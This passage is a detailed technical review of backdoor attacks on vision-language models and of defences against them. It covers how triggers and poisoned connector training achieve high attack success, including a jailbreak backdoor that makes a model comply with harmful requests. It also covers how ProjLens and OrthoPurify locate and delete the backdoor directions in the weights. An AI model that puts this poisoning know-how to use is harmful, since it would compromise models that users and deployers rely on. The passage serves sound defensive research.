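*VL-Trojan* reports that the features of triggered and clean images overlap. This creates a conflict in training, because the attacker wants different answers to nearly identical inputs. With 116 poisoned examples, 0.5% of the training set, an ordinary patch trigger reached an attack success rate of 37.3% on COCO. Two subtler triggers, a sinusoidal pattern and one hidden in the image's frequencies, stayed below 1%.

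To design their own trigger, the team trained a generator to make the encoder's vectors for triggered images unlike those for the clean originals, and also similar to one another. This image trigger alone reached 99.9%. At half the poisoning rate, they tested the two goals separately:

| Image trigger | ASR on COCO |
|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.7% |
| Optimised only to cluster triggered images | 16.6% |
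| Optimised only to separate them from clean images | 89.0% |
| Optimised for both | 96.7% |

Separation accounted for most of the attack's success, as the conflict explanation predicts. The attack also depended on the encoder the trigger was designed for. Designing it for a CLIP encoder other than the victim's reduced ASR to 1.1% with ViT-B/16 and 0.7% with ViT-H/14, although a trigger designed for a ResNet-50 still reached 64.6%. In the two failed cases, training the later parts of the model could not make up for the trigger's weak trace in the victim encoder's output.

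Yet TrojVLM succeeded with plain coloured squares, so a frozen encoder makes ordinary triggers harder to learn but not impossible. This is probably partly because TrojVLM gives poisoned examples more weight. Its objective, as written, averages clean and poisoned examples separately, so the poisoned tenth of the data counts as much as everything else. *VL-Trojan* averages over all the data together, so its 116 poisoned examples out of roughly 23,000 count for only 0.5%. TrojVLM's attacker controls the training, while *VL-Trojan*'s can only contribute data.

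The architectures also differ. OpenFlamingo's trainable parts include cross-attention layers inserted inside the language model, which bring in visual information at several depths rather than only as a prompt at the input. *VL-Trojan* is still a connector attack in the sense that the original encoder and language model stay frozen.

### VLOOD and the problem of firing only on the trigger

TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has the victim's training data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues, a team that overlaps with TrojVLM's, removed this assumption in a follow-up attack called VLOOD, described in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They again trained only the Q-Former, using 3,000 image-text pairs from a different dataset and a poisoned copy of each.

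With the ordinary loss, the model inserted the target text for 99.9% of triggered images on Flickr8k, but also for 62.7% of clean ones. Measuring ASR only on triggered images would have missed this failure. The connector had learned to elicit the target text but had not properly tied it to the trigger. This fits the learned-prompt explanation, because a prompt that always adds the phrase is simpler than one that depends on a small patch.

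VLOOD changes the training in three ways:

- On clean images, it penalises differences between the output probabilities of the backdoored model and those of the original.
- On triggered images, it penalises the distance between the predicted word vectors and the correct ones, to keep the description accurate.
- After each pass through the data, it shifts weight between the clean and poisoned losses according to how well the model is doing on each.

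Adding only the first of these parts to the ordinary loss removed the false alarms but also erased the backdoor, with an ASR of zero on triggered images. Adding only the reweighting gave an ASR of 99.9% on triggered images and zero on clean ones, but reduced clean CIDEr to 104.0, compared with 113.5 for the clean model. The full method kept the same success rates, with a clean CIDEr of 115.0.

Question answering performance dropped more, with accuracy on clean images falling from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. ASRs were about 98%. A connector can still hold the backdoor when the attacker lacks matching data, but performance on the normal task may drop.

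### The same attacks on newer models

BLIP-2 dates from early 2023, so the original TrojVLM figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated both attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B, training only the connector on 3,000 examples. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) plants the same attacks in the same two models, also with the encoder and language model fixed. Yang and colleagues obtained these results before applying their repair, which brought every ASR in the table to zero:

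| Model and task | TrojVLM ASR | TrojVLM clean score | VLOOD ASR | VLOOD clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 100% | 107.7 | 81.6% | 117.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions | 99.8% | 75.4 | 99.4% | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, captions | 100% | 79.2 | 99.8% | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions | 100% | 83.7 | 100% | 85.3 |

TrojVLM still works, but its near-perfect success rates do not measure how easy the attack is, because Yang and colleagues chose poisoning rates high enough to make the attacks strong. It is also sometimes easier to notice than it was on BLIP-2. TrojVLM lowered LLaVA's caption score by almost 18 points from the 125.2 reached after clean fine-tuning, but lowered Qwen3-VL's question-answering score by only about half a point from 84.2. VLOOD's caption score of 25.0 on Qwen3-VL is so low that users would probably notice. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score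 to the attack's additional loss terms.

TrojVLM's LLaVA results are also relevant to the ImgTrojan finding, which comes from the same model. LLaVA's projector held TrojVLM's backdoor even though it processes each patch separately, so a connector can hold a backdoor without the Q-Former's ability to compare patches. This makes sense for a small local trigger, because the encoder's vectors at the trigger's location can carry the whole signal.

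Qwen3-VL complicates the comparison with a learned prompt. Its connector supplies visual tokens at the input, but additional modules, called DeepStack, feed visual features into intermediate layers of the language model. The attack could use either route or both, and we cannot tell which from a high ASR alone.

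## Inside a poisoned projector: the ProjLens study

The results for TrojVLM and VLOOD show that LLaVA's projector can hold a backdoor, but they don't show what the projector learns. It may learn to recognise the trigger, or it may learn something simpler while the frozen encoder recognises the trigger. ProjLens (April 2026) investigated this by training only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B on poisoned data, then examining its weights, its internal neurons and the visual tokens it produces.

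ProjLens concludes that a poisoned projector shifts every visual token in the same direction, toward the target output, and that tokens with the largest image features shift the most. The experiments give fairly good evidence that a few directions in the weights can carry a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that feature size activates the backdoor.

### Four attacks that worked and two that failed

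The team planted four backdoors in separate copies of the projector, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones:

| Backdoor | Images | Trigger | Target output | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | VQAv2 | faint noise over the whole image | a fixed refusal of 18 words | 91.8% |
| Injection | Flickr30k | green square of 14×14 pixels in a fixed place | the normal caption plus a sentence announcing the backdoor | 98.3% |
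| Hijack | COCO | red prohibition sign in a random place | a caption about a flying pink elephant | 97.0% |
| Jailbreak | VLBreakBench | the picture redrawn as an oil painting | compliance with a harmful request | 82.0% |

These targets require different information in the visual tokens. For the refusal and the hijack, the model can ignore the picture. For the injection, the tokens must still represent the picture while also triggering the extra sentence. For the jailbreak, the projector probably only has to make the model open with a phrase like "Sure, here is a response", after which the frozen language backbone generates the harmful content.

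Two other triggers failed. A green square of 7×7 pixels gave an ASR of 1.5%, and noise confined to a 14×14-pixel area gave 7.65%. The noise had the same standard deviation as in the refusal attack, so it probably failed because it covered such a small area. The team thinks the projector could not turn such weak patterns into distinct features, but the frozen encoder may be just as responsible. A 7×7 square covers at most a quarter of one of CLIP's 14×14 patches and may barely change the encoder's output. TrojVLM reached 66.4% with an even smaller square, but it used a larger connector and a loss that gave poisoned examples more weight.

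The team also measured how probable the target output was, whether or not the model actually wrote it:

P = exp[(1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ* | image, question, earlier target tokens)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the target, and the sum runs over all of them. P is the geometric mean of their probabilities, each conditioned on the target tokens before it. Poisoning raised P even on clean images, though the model still responded to them normally.

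P can be high even when the model rarely produces the refusal. If the first token of a 20-token refusal has a probability of 1% and each of the others 90%, P is 0.72, but a model that samples its words would begin this refusal only about once in a hundred attempts. The rise in P does show that poisoned training changed the projector's output for clean images too, and any account of the mechanism has to explain why.

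### A probe for the trigger

ProjLens tests whether the projector's output separates triggered images from clean ones. It makes a triggered copy of each clean image and trains a probe on the averaged visual tokens to tell them apart. The probe's score is F1, which combines the share of flagged images that contain the trigger with the share of triggered images that the probe flags.

The F1 score was 98.2% for the jailbreak, 85.7% for the refusal, 82.1% for the injection and 19.4% for the failed 7×7 square. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, a score of 19.4% means the probe missed about 80 to 90% of the triggered ones. The team reports a positive correlation between F1 and ASR, and infers that a backdoor can form only if the projector turns the trigger into distinct features.

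That correlation depends on including the failed attacks. Among the three successful attacks, the jailbreak had the highest F1 and the lowest ASR, while the injection had the lowest F1 and the highest ASR. Averaging the tokens probably explains the reversal, since an oil-painting filter changes all 576 tokens but a 14×14 square overlaps only one to four patches. The language backbone receives each token separately and evidently detected the green square more reliably than the probe did.

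The appendix defines the probe only for the poisoned projector, so there is no clean-projector score for comparison. A clean projector might give similar scores, especially for the jailbreak, since CLIP can presumably distinguish an oil painting from a photograph without poisoning.

A projector can only amplify differences already present in the frozen encoder's output. The probe's success therefore shows that information about the trigger reaches the language backbone, but not how much the poisoned projector contributed to this.

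### Removing and adding directions in the weights

The team applied SVD to the weight update ΔW of each of the projector's two layers. The backdoor did not appear as one very large direction, although the team had expected it to. The largest singular value was about 2.1 in the jailbreak model and below 1.7 in the others. The top direction accounted for less than half of the update's variance in the jailbreak model and about 20% in the others.

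This result is unsurprising, although the team calls it a paradox. Most of the training examples were clean, so much of ΔW should reflect ordinary learning. Yang and colleagues later found that poisoned and benign updates to the same projector have nearly identical singular values. Singular values are therefore of little use for telling whether a projector contains a backdoor.

The next experiment is the strongest in the study because it changes the model and observes the result. Let ΔWₖ be the sum of the k largest terms of the update. The team tried to remove the backdoor by subtracting these terms from the poisoned weights, and to create it by adding them to the clean weights:

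W(removed) = W(poisoned) − ΔWₖ

W(added) = W(clean) + ΔWₖ

For removal, ProjLens reports task scores instead of attack success rate. The scores must come from triggered images, since the refusal model starts at 6% and would do far better on clean images. A higher score therefore suggests a weaker backdoor.

| Backdoor and score | Layer changed | Before | 1 direction removed | 2 removed | 5 removed |
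|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answer accuracy | first | 6.0% | 20.8% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
| | second | 6.0% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
| Injection, CIDEr | first | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| | second | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Hijack, CIDEr | first | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | second | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Jailbreak, harmless answers | first | 28.9% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
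| | second | 29.9% | 37.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

(CIDEr here is on a scale where 1 corresponds to 100 in the captioning scores for TrojVLM.)

Removal worked best on the refusal backdoor, where taking two directions out of either layer restored most of the model's accuracy. This backdoor therefore needed the changes to both layers. The jailbreak depended mainly on the first layer and the hijack mainly on the second.

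The removals had little measured effect on the injection backdoor, but CIDEr is a poor way to judge it. The backdoored model already writes a normal caption and adds a sentence, so removing the backdoor completely might raise the score only slightly. The drop to 0.31 after changes to the second layer could mean that the captions got worse, whether or not the extra sentence disappeared. Measuring ASR after each removal would have shown whether the backdoor still worked.

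The jailbreak score has a different weakness, because nonsensical responses also count as harmless. Without a score on clean images, the large rise from 28.9% to 86.9% does not show that the model still worked properly.

Adding directions was harder than removing them. For the refusal backdoor, adding the top direction gave an ASR of 0%, while adding the top three to both layers gave 75.4%. Those six directions take about 40,000 numbers to specify, or 0.2% of the projector's weights. So a very small part of the update can produce most of this backdoor's effect.

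It is less certain that the largest directions are the right ones to remove. As a control for their own repair method, Yang and colleagues deleted a few directions chosen at random from the ten largest in poisoned LLaVA projectors. The resulting ASR ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random draw. A drop after deleting one large direction could therefore be partly luck, and ProjLens has no comparable control.

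### The search for trigger neurons

The projector has 4,096 hidden neurons between its two layers, with activations GELU(W₁x + b₁). The team looked for neurons that stay inactive on clean images but respond to the trigger. For each neuron, they measured the average activation and how often the activation was positive, on both clean and triggered images. In the refusal model, the distribution of these values across neurons was almost identical for the two sets of images, and no separate group of neurons responded only to the trigger.

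This makes a large group of dedicated trigger neurons unlikely. A few could still exist, because they would barely alter the overall distribution across 4,096 neurons. Two neurons could swap roles without changing it. A more sensitive test would compare each neuron's response to a clean image with its response to the same image with the trigger added.

The result fits the low-rank findings. A single direction in the first layer's update typically affects many neurons slightly, and the second layer can add up those changes. Pruning individual neurons would then be a poor way to remove the backdoor, since no one neuron carries much of it.

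### How the visual tokens move

The weights gave no simple picture, so the team turned to the projector's output. For each image, they compared the visual tokens from the clean projector with those from the poisoned one. With E for the encoder and C for the projector, the difference is

ΔE(x) = C(poisoned)(E(x)) − C(clean)(E(x))

This is a matrix with 576 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns. SVD splits it into terms of the form σuvᵀ. The vector v is a direction in the language backbone's input space, and u contains one number for each token. Token j moves along v by σ times the j-th entry of u.

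Some singular values exceeded 800. ProjLens contrasts these with the small values in the weight update, but the two scales are not comparable because the larger values accumulate over hundreds of tokens with large feature vectors. The top direction hardly changed from image to image. Its similarity between clean and triggered images was above 99% for three of the backdoors and 92.4% for the refusal backdoor. How far individual tokens moved was much less consistent, with similarities of roughly 33 to 46%.

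So the trigger does not move the tokens in a new direction. If this top direction drives the backdoor, triggered and clean images can differ only in how far their tokens move along it. The smaller SVD terms might also distinguish triggered from clean images, but the team focused on the largest term.

ProjLens interprets the shared direction with the logit lens, which compares a vector with the language model's word vectors and lists the closest matches. For the refusal backdoor, "given" and "nor" often ranked first (40%), and "I" and "m" were also prominent (32% each). The refusal begins "I'm sorry" and contains the word "given", so ProjLens argues that the projector pushes visual tokens toward the target text. The match is suggestive but incomplete, since "nor" does not occur in the refusal. ProjLens shows this analysis for only one of the four backdoors.

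ProjLens then compared how far each token moved with the norm of its image feature, which is the length of the vector that the encoder produced for that patch. The correlation was above 0.95, so tokens from patches with longer vectors tended to move further.

### The proposed mechanism in a toy example

From these results the team derives what it calls the Trojan Projection Hypothesis. In simplified form,

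poisoned token ≈ clean token + c · ‖x‖ · v

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the image feature, v is the shared direction and c is a constant. On this account, a trigger changes the norms of some image features, those tokens move further along v, and the language backbone switches to the target output.

Suppose c is 0.1 and the language backbone refuses when a token's shift exceeds 6. If a patch in a clean image has a feature of norm 40, its token shifts by 4 and the model answers normally. The trigger raises that norm to 70, so the token shifts by 7 and the model refuses.

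The same example can explain why the target becomes more probable on clean images. Let the probability of a refusal be 1/(1 + e^(6 − s)), where s is the shift:

| Case | Shift | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0 | 0.2% |
| Clean image after poisoning | 4 | 12% |
| Triggered image after poisoning | 7 | 73% |

Poisoning makes a refusal far more likely on the clean image, but a model that always picks the more probable option still answers it.

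If the backdoor works this way, the projector doesn't need to recognise the trigger. The frozen encoder produces a larger feature when the trigger is present, the projector adds a shift in a fixed direction, scaled to the size of that feature, and the language backbone turns the shift into a refusal. The projector's changed weights would store the backdoor, but the encoder and backbone would do most of the processing.

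### Problems with the norm explanation

The correlation between norm and movement does not show that the norm causes the backdoor to activate, because a similar correlation would probably appear without any backdoor. If fine-tuning changes a linear layer's weights by ΔW, its output for input x changes by ΔWx, and doubling x doubles that change. The projector is not exactly linear because of GELU, but larger inputs should still tend to produce larger shifts after almost any fine-tuning. A projector fine-tuned on clean data would be the natural comparison.

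Ordinary images also contain features with very large norms. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that most image features in LLaVA-1.5-7B had norms below 60, but typically three to five per image had norms above 100. In the toy example, a token with a norm of 100 would shift by 10, giving a 98% probability of refusal. If the backdoored model worked this way, it would refuse nearly every ordinary photograph, but it does not.

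A few such outliers can also inflate a correlation. Suppose 571 tokens have norms of about 45 (standard deviation 5) and shifts that vary by about 10%, unrelated to the norms. Adding five tokens with norms of 120 that shift five times as far raises the correlation from about zero to about 0.79. ProjLens reports a higher value, so outliers may not be the whole explanation, but repeating the analysis without them would be an easy check.

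The same outliers might account for the shared direction, since SVD gives most weight to the tokens that move furthest. Luo and colleagues found that high-norm tokens strongly activate the same three dimensions inside the language backbone, regardless of the image. If these tokens also resemble one another when they leave the projector, fine-tuning would move them in similar directions in every image. Their positions vary between images, which would explain why the amount of movement at each position is so inconsistent. The refusal words found with the logit lens are evidence against this explanation, but they also need to be compared with those from a cleanly fine-tuned projector.

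The hypothesis works poorly for small triggers even if the language backbone responds to the average shift across tokens instead of a single token's shift. Suppose a clean image has 572 features of norm 40 and four of norm 100, for an average of 40.42. If a green square raises one feature from 40 to 70, the average becomes 40.47. A change that small could hardly account for an ASR of 98.3%. Noise over the whole image could shift the average more, so the hypothesis may suit some triggers better than others.

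It is also unclear how much a high norm matters to the language backbone. Luo and colleagues found that high-norm tokens each received about seven times as much attention as ordinary ones. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) instead reports that the language model largely disregards such tokens. If this holds for LLaVA, a trigger would need to do more than enlarge a feature.

The ProjLens correlation also does not directly connect the norm to the trigger. In its appendix, ProjLens treats high-norm tokens as those containing the trigger, but the calculation compares norms with movements, not with the trigger's location. A direct test would rescale the features of a triggered image to their clean norms while keeping their directions. If ASR collapsed, the change in norm would be necessary for the attack. The reverse test would enlarge the features of a clean image and check whether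 the target output appeared. Without such tests, the mechanism remains a hypothesis, though removing and adding directions works whether or not it is correct.

### A re-test on older attacks

A later study tried the removal method on other backdoors, with mixed results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained only LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector on 6,000 COCO images, 5% of them poisoned. The target was a five-word phrase. They then removed the single largest direction from each projector layer:

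| Attack | Trigger | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | noise patch in a random place | 100% | 0% |
| Blended | faint picture over the whole image | 99.9% | 28.8% |
| ISSBA | hidden pattern that differs by image | 99.5% | 0% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 99.1% | 16.9% |
| TrojVLM | noise patch in the upper-left corner | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| VLOOD | noise patch in the upper-left corner | 99.6% | 1.3% |

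The method eliminated two backdoors and nearly eliminated a third, but left TrojVLM almost intact. The kind of trigger does not easily explain the difference between TrojVLM and VLOOD. Zhang and colleagues used the same patch for both, inserted the same phrase into the caption and trained both with the ordinary loss. Yet TrojVLM ended up at 90.5% and VLOOD at 1.3%, so the largest direction seems an unreliable guide to where a backdoor is stored.

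Zhang and colleagues had no official code and worked from their own reading of ProjLens, so their replication was not exact. They took the difference between the poisoned weights and a reference labeled W_FT, which they do not define but which appears to be a projector fine-tuned on clean data. ProjLens describes its difference as that between the weights before and after the backdoor was injected. The two differences may have different top directions, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes the weights.

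They also measured ASR while the model used FastV, which saves computation by discarding visual tokens that receive little attention. It kept 64 of the 576 tokens. Pruning can leave the trigger's tokens in place while removing much of the rest of the picture, which might help a weakened backdoor survive. The 90.5% for TrojVLM could therefore be lower with all tokens present. Removing only one direction per layer is also a strict test, since removing two worked better against the refusal backdoor in ProjLens.

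### Why ImgTrojan's projector did so badly

ProjLens planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector with ASRs of 82 to 98%. In the ImgTrojan experiment, Tao and colleagues trained the same part of the same model, got ASRs of 8.8% and 22.3%, and concluded that the backdoor could not form there. That conclusion is too broad given the ProjLens results and those of Zhang and colleagues, who reached at least 98.6% on COCO with each of the six attacks above when the model used all its visual tokens. The low ASRs must have come from something specific to ImgTrojan.

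One obvious difference is the poisoning rate, which was 1% for ImgTrojan and 10% for ProjLens. A small patch failed at about 1% in the BackdoorVLM experiments, so 1% might have been too low for a projector-only attack with any ordinary trigger.

The two studies also used different kinds of trigger, which makes the gap between them much wider than the percentages alone would. In the BadNet attack, Zhang and colleagues used all 300 poisoned images to train the projector to respond to a noise patch. In ImgTrojan, each of the 92 poisoned photographs was its own trigger, so the projector had only one example of each to learn from. This is probably the most important difference, although no one has isolated its effect by training a projector on the same targets with both kinds of trigger.

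The target's length may matter less than its familiarity to the model. ImgTrojan's Hypo prompt has 29 words in the version Tao and colleagues print, compared with 18 for the ProjLens refusal. Vicuna can already produce refusals and will readily continue one once it has written "I'm sorry". The Hypo prompt consists of odd instructions that the model would rarely write when asked for a description, so a frozen language backbone may need much more precise visual tokens to produce it than to produce a refusal.

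The ProjLens jailbreak is the closest comparison to ImgTrojan because both are meant to produce harmful answers. With no directions removed, only about 29% of the answers to triggered images were harmless. The ProjLens trigger makes the model comply with the harmful request directly, whereas in ImgTrojan's two-round version the model must first write a jailbreak prompt and then be influenced by it. The projector can evidently hold a jailbreak backdoor, provided the visual tokens only have to make the language model comply.

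LoRA is unlikely to have left ImgTrojan's projector too little freedom to learn the attack. Yang and colleagues used LoRA to plant two patch-triggered backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector, and both had an ASR of 100%. Tao and colleagues also do not say whether they applied LoRA to the projector itself.

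## Backdoor directions in the weight update: the OrthoPurify study

*ProjLens* ranked the directions of a poisoned weight update by size, but ranking by size cannot distinguish the backdoor from the ordinary task the projector learned at the same time. Yang and colleagues trained a second projector on clean data and looked for directions that only the poisoned update contains. Their repair method, OrthoPurify (October 2026), deletes those directions from the weights.

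OrthoPurify cut the attack success rate to zero or near zero for every attack not designed to evade it, whether the attack had changed the connector, the vision encoder or the whole model. This is good evidence that a visual backdoor depends on a few directions in the weights, but weaker evidence about which component holds the backdoor, because Yang and colleagues repaired all the trained parts at once.

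### Comparing two updates by their angles

Yang and colleagues took the input directions v of the k largest SVD terms in a poisoned update, and the same from a clean one. Matching them one by one would be misleading, because two updates can cover the same set of inputs with differently mixed directions. Principal angles compare the sets as wholes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one set's span and any direction in the other's. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the kth. If the columns of V₁ are the poisoned directions and those of V₂ the clean ones, a single SVD gives all the angles:

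V₁ᵀV₂ = P · diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ) · Qᵀ

An angle near 0° means the two updates share a direction, while an angle near 90° means the poisoned update uses a direction the clean one lacks.

Yang and colleagues planted six types of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector and compared five directions from each resulting weight update with five from a clean update. Most of the angles between the backdoored and clean directions were below 30°, but in every attack one exceeded 70°. They call this pattern "direction hijacking", meaning that poisoned training leaves the singular values almost unchanged but diverts a few of the update's directions from the task to the backdoor.

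The small angles are more surprising than the large one, because two unrelated directions in the first layer's 1,024-dimensional input space almost always meet within about five degrees of a right angle. Angles below 30° therefore show that both training runs learned much the same thing. An angle above 70° shows only that a direction has no counterpart in the other run, which could also result from chance differences between the runs. OrthoPurify found directions to delete even in cleanly fine-tuned models, so a large angle does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The case for hijacking depends on the effect of removing the direction.

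### From a short clean run to a repair

A defender who suspects a model won't have a clean twin of it. OrthoPurify builds a rough substitute from the original weights and then works on each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect weights to get ΔW, and take its ten largest input directions.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original connector on 64 clean examples for eight gradient steps, and take the ten largest input directions of that update.
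3. Compute the principal angles and select the suspect directions with angles above 50°. These form the columns of a matrix D.
4. Replace the suspect weights W with W − ΔW D Dᵀ.

None of these steps uses the trigger or the target output. The procedure took 46 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

If an input lies along a column of D, the repaired layer gives the same output as the layer did before any fine-tuning. If an input is perpendicular to every column of D, the repaired layer gives the same output as the fine-tuned layer.

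A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Suppose the first input measures ordinary image content and the second rises when the trigger is present. The first output helps to describe the picture, and the second pushes the language backbone toward the target phrase. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, let

original weights = [1 0; 0 1],  ΔW = [1 0; 0 3],  suspect weights W = [2 0; 0 4]

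The largest singular value of ΔW is 3, and its input direction is (0, 1). Suppose the short clean run has (0.94, 0.34) as its largest direction. The cosine of the angle between them is 0 × 0.94 + 1 × 0.34 = 0.34, so the angle is about 70°. This exceeds 50°, so D is the single column (0, 1), and

D Dᵀ = [0 0; 0 1],  ΔW D Dᵀ = [0 0; 0 3],  repaired weights = [2 0; 0 1]

| Weights | Output for a clean image (1, 0) | Output for a triggered image (1, 1) |
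|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Suspect | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Repaired | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

The repaired layer keeps what it learned about ordinary images, and its response to the trigger falls from 4 to the original 1.

The clean run can be short because the method needs only the directions of the clean update, not its size. Gradients from similar data tend to point the same way, so further steps mostly lengthen the update. The hijacked directions found after two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean projector. Yang and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks as the number of steps grows, provided there is a clear gap between the kth singular value of the average gradient and the next one. They infer this gap from the fast convergence rather than measuring it. The match is imperfect, since up to 17% of the update's energy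 (its squared size) along the hijacked directions survived the repair.

### Removing the directions and keeping only them

Deleting the hijacked directions from LLaVA's projector lowered ASR to zero for all six attacks. Two controls also deleted the same number of directions from the top ten, selected at random in one control and by closest match to the clean update in the other.

| Attack | Directions deleted | ASR, hijacked deleted | Mean ASR, random deleted | ASR, best-matching deleted |
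|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3 | 0% | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Blended | 5 | 0% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| WaNet | 4 | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0% | 42.7% | 4.5% |

The hijacked directions made up 3 to 15% of the update's energy, compared with 10 to 26% for the best-matching directions. Deleting the hijacked directions also did less harm, leaving clean CIDEr scores of 122 to 132, compared with 110 to 122 after deleting the best-matching ones. The repair therefore does not work simply by erasing a large part of what the projector learned.

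The random control suggests that very few directions matter. TrojVLM's mean attack success rate of 60.0% came from five random draws with a standard deviation of 49.0 points, which is consistent with three draws that left the rate at 100% and two that reduced it to zero. Such a split would make sense if the outcome depended on whether a draw included one particular direction.

But a backdoor needs more than the hijacked directions. Deleting the best-matching directions also stopped WaNet and ISSBA, and nearly stopped VLOOD. Keeping only the hijacked directions in the real projector gave a low ASR, which is further evidence of this. In the toy layer, by contrast, keeping only (0, 1) would preserve the full response of 4 to the trigger. Yang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor relies on the surrounding task directions to produce its output. The hijacked directions may instead carry only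 part of the push toward the target phrase and be too weak alone. Scaling them up would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why ProjLens could rebuild a backdoor

*ProjLens* rebuilt a refusal backdoor with an ASR of 75.4% from three directions per layer, which seems to contradict the weak result from keeping only hijacked directions. The two studies use the same operation but choose the directions differently. If D is a single singular vector v, then ΔW D Dᵀ is exactly the SVD term σuvᵀ that *ProjLens* adds or subtracts.

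ProjLens kept the three largest directions of each layer, even if clean training would also have produced them, so its selection probably included directions for the ordinary task as well as the backdoor. Yang and colleagues kept only directions that clean training would not have produced. The mixed selection worked better, as expected if a backdoor needs both kinds of direction.

The target outputs may also explain part of the difference. ProjLens used a refusal, which the language backbone readily generates, whereas Yang and colleagues used the phrase "you have been hacked lol". No one has applied both selection rules to the same poisoned projector.

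Choosing directions by size can work when the new behaviour dominates the update. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the largest directions in the weight differences of fine-tuned text-only models correspond to new behaviours. In a poisoned projector, however, the largest new behaviour may be the legitimate task. This could explain why TrojVLM still worked after Zhang and colleagues deleted the largest direction from each layer. In the OrthoPurify experiments, TrojVLM also still worked after the directions closest to clean training were removed, but it failed when the hijacked ones were removed. The two teams trained separate models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

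### Results by trained component

The main tests covered the connectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with six attacks on captioning and six on question answering. ASR fell to 0% in all 24 cases. Each test used 512 triggered images, so the true rate in any one case is probably below about 0.6%. Yang and colleagues then varied the model and the parts that the attacker trained:

| Part trained | Model | BadNet ASR | TrojVLM ASR | Clean CIDEr, BadNet | Clean CIDEr, TrojVLM |
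|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.4% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 121.5 → 125.9 | 107.7 → 130.1 |
| Projector, with LoRA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.6% | 124.4 → 123.5 | 124.5 → 124.4 |
| Projector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 129.5 → 131.2 | 127.4 → 134.6 |
| Connector | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% | 62.6 → 55.0 | 60.6 → 58.4 |
| Connector | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.8% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 70.9 → 71.6 | 79.2 → 74.1 |
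| Encoder and projector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 125.7 → 131.5 | 122.9 → 120.8 |
| Whole model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 131.2 → 133.4 | 128.5 → 134.5 |

The OrthoPurify study also tested BadVision, an attack that changes only the vision encoder. The repair cut its attack success rate (ASR) from 96.88% to 6.84%, while the false-alarm rate on clean images was 2.73%. If this test also used 512 images, those rates correspond to 35 and 14 images, so a small part of the backdoor probably survived. On a CLIP encoder used as an image classifier, the repair lowered BadNet's ASR from 95.3% to zero and left accuracy at about 71%.

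Hijacked directions can therefore occur in an encoder as well as in a connector. The runs in which the attacker trained several parts do not show which of them held the backdoor, because the repair covered every trained matrix. When the attacker trained the whole model, the backdoor could have been in the encoder, the projector, the language backbone or some combination of them. Yang and colleagues report no test that repairs one component at a time.

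The same gap affects Qwen3-VL. The attacker trained both parts of its connector, the DeepStack layers and the Merger module that supplies the input tokens, and the repair treated both. The zero ASRs show that the method can handle a connector spread over several depths, but not which route the backdoor takes. The repair also lowered clean-image accuracy more on this model in some cases, such as BadNet on question answering, where it fell from 84.2 to 80.0.

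The experiments also don't cover the common practice of adapting these models by training the projector fully and the language backbone with LoRA. In the LoRA test, the attacker changed only the projector.

### What a defender needs

OrthoPurify needs the exact original weights, so a defender cannot use it on a projector that a contractor has trained from scratch.

The clean examples are easier to obtain. Eight were enough to bring ASR to zero in the four LLaVA attacks tested this way. The examples can also come from a different source, though clean utility is then lower. With images from Flickr30k instead of COCO, the BadNet repair still gave an ASR of 0%, but CIDEr was 111.8 instead of 125.9. Using questions and answers instead of captions gave a CIDEr of 119.3.

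The changes in performance on clean inputs are harder to interpret than the table suggests. TrojVLM's caption score rose by 22 points after the repair, but a cleanly fine-tuned LLaVA model's score also rose, from 125.2 to 133.1, so some of TrojVLM's gain may be unrelated to the backdoor. On question answering, the clean model's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 66.9, and the VLOOD model's fell from 70.2 to 61.4. Running OrthoPurify on every model as a precaution, as Yang and colleagues suggest, could therefore harm some that were never poisoned.

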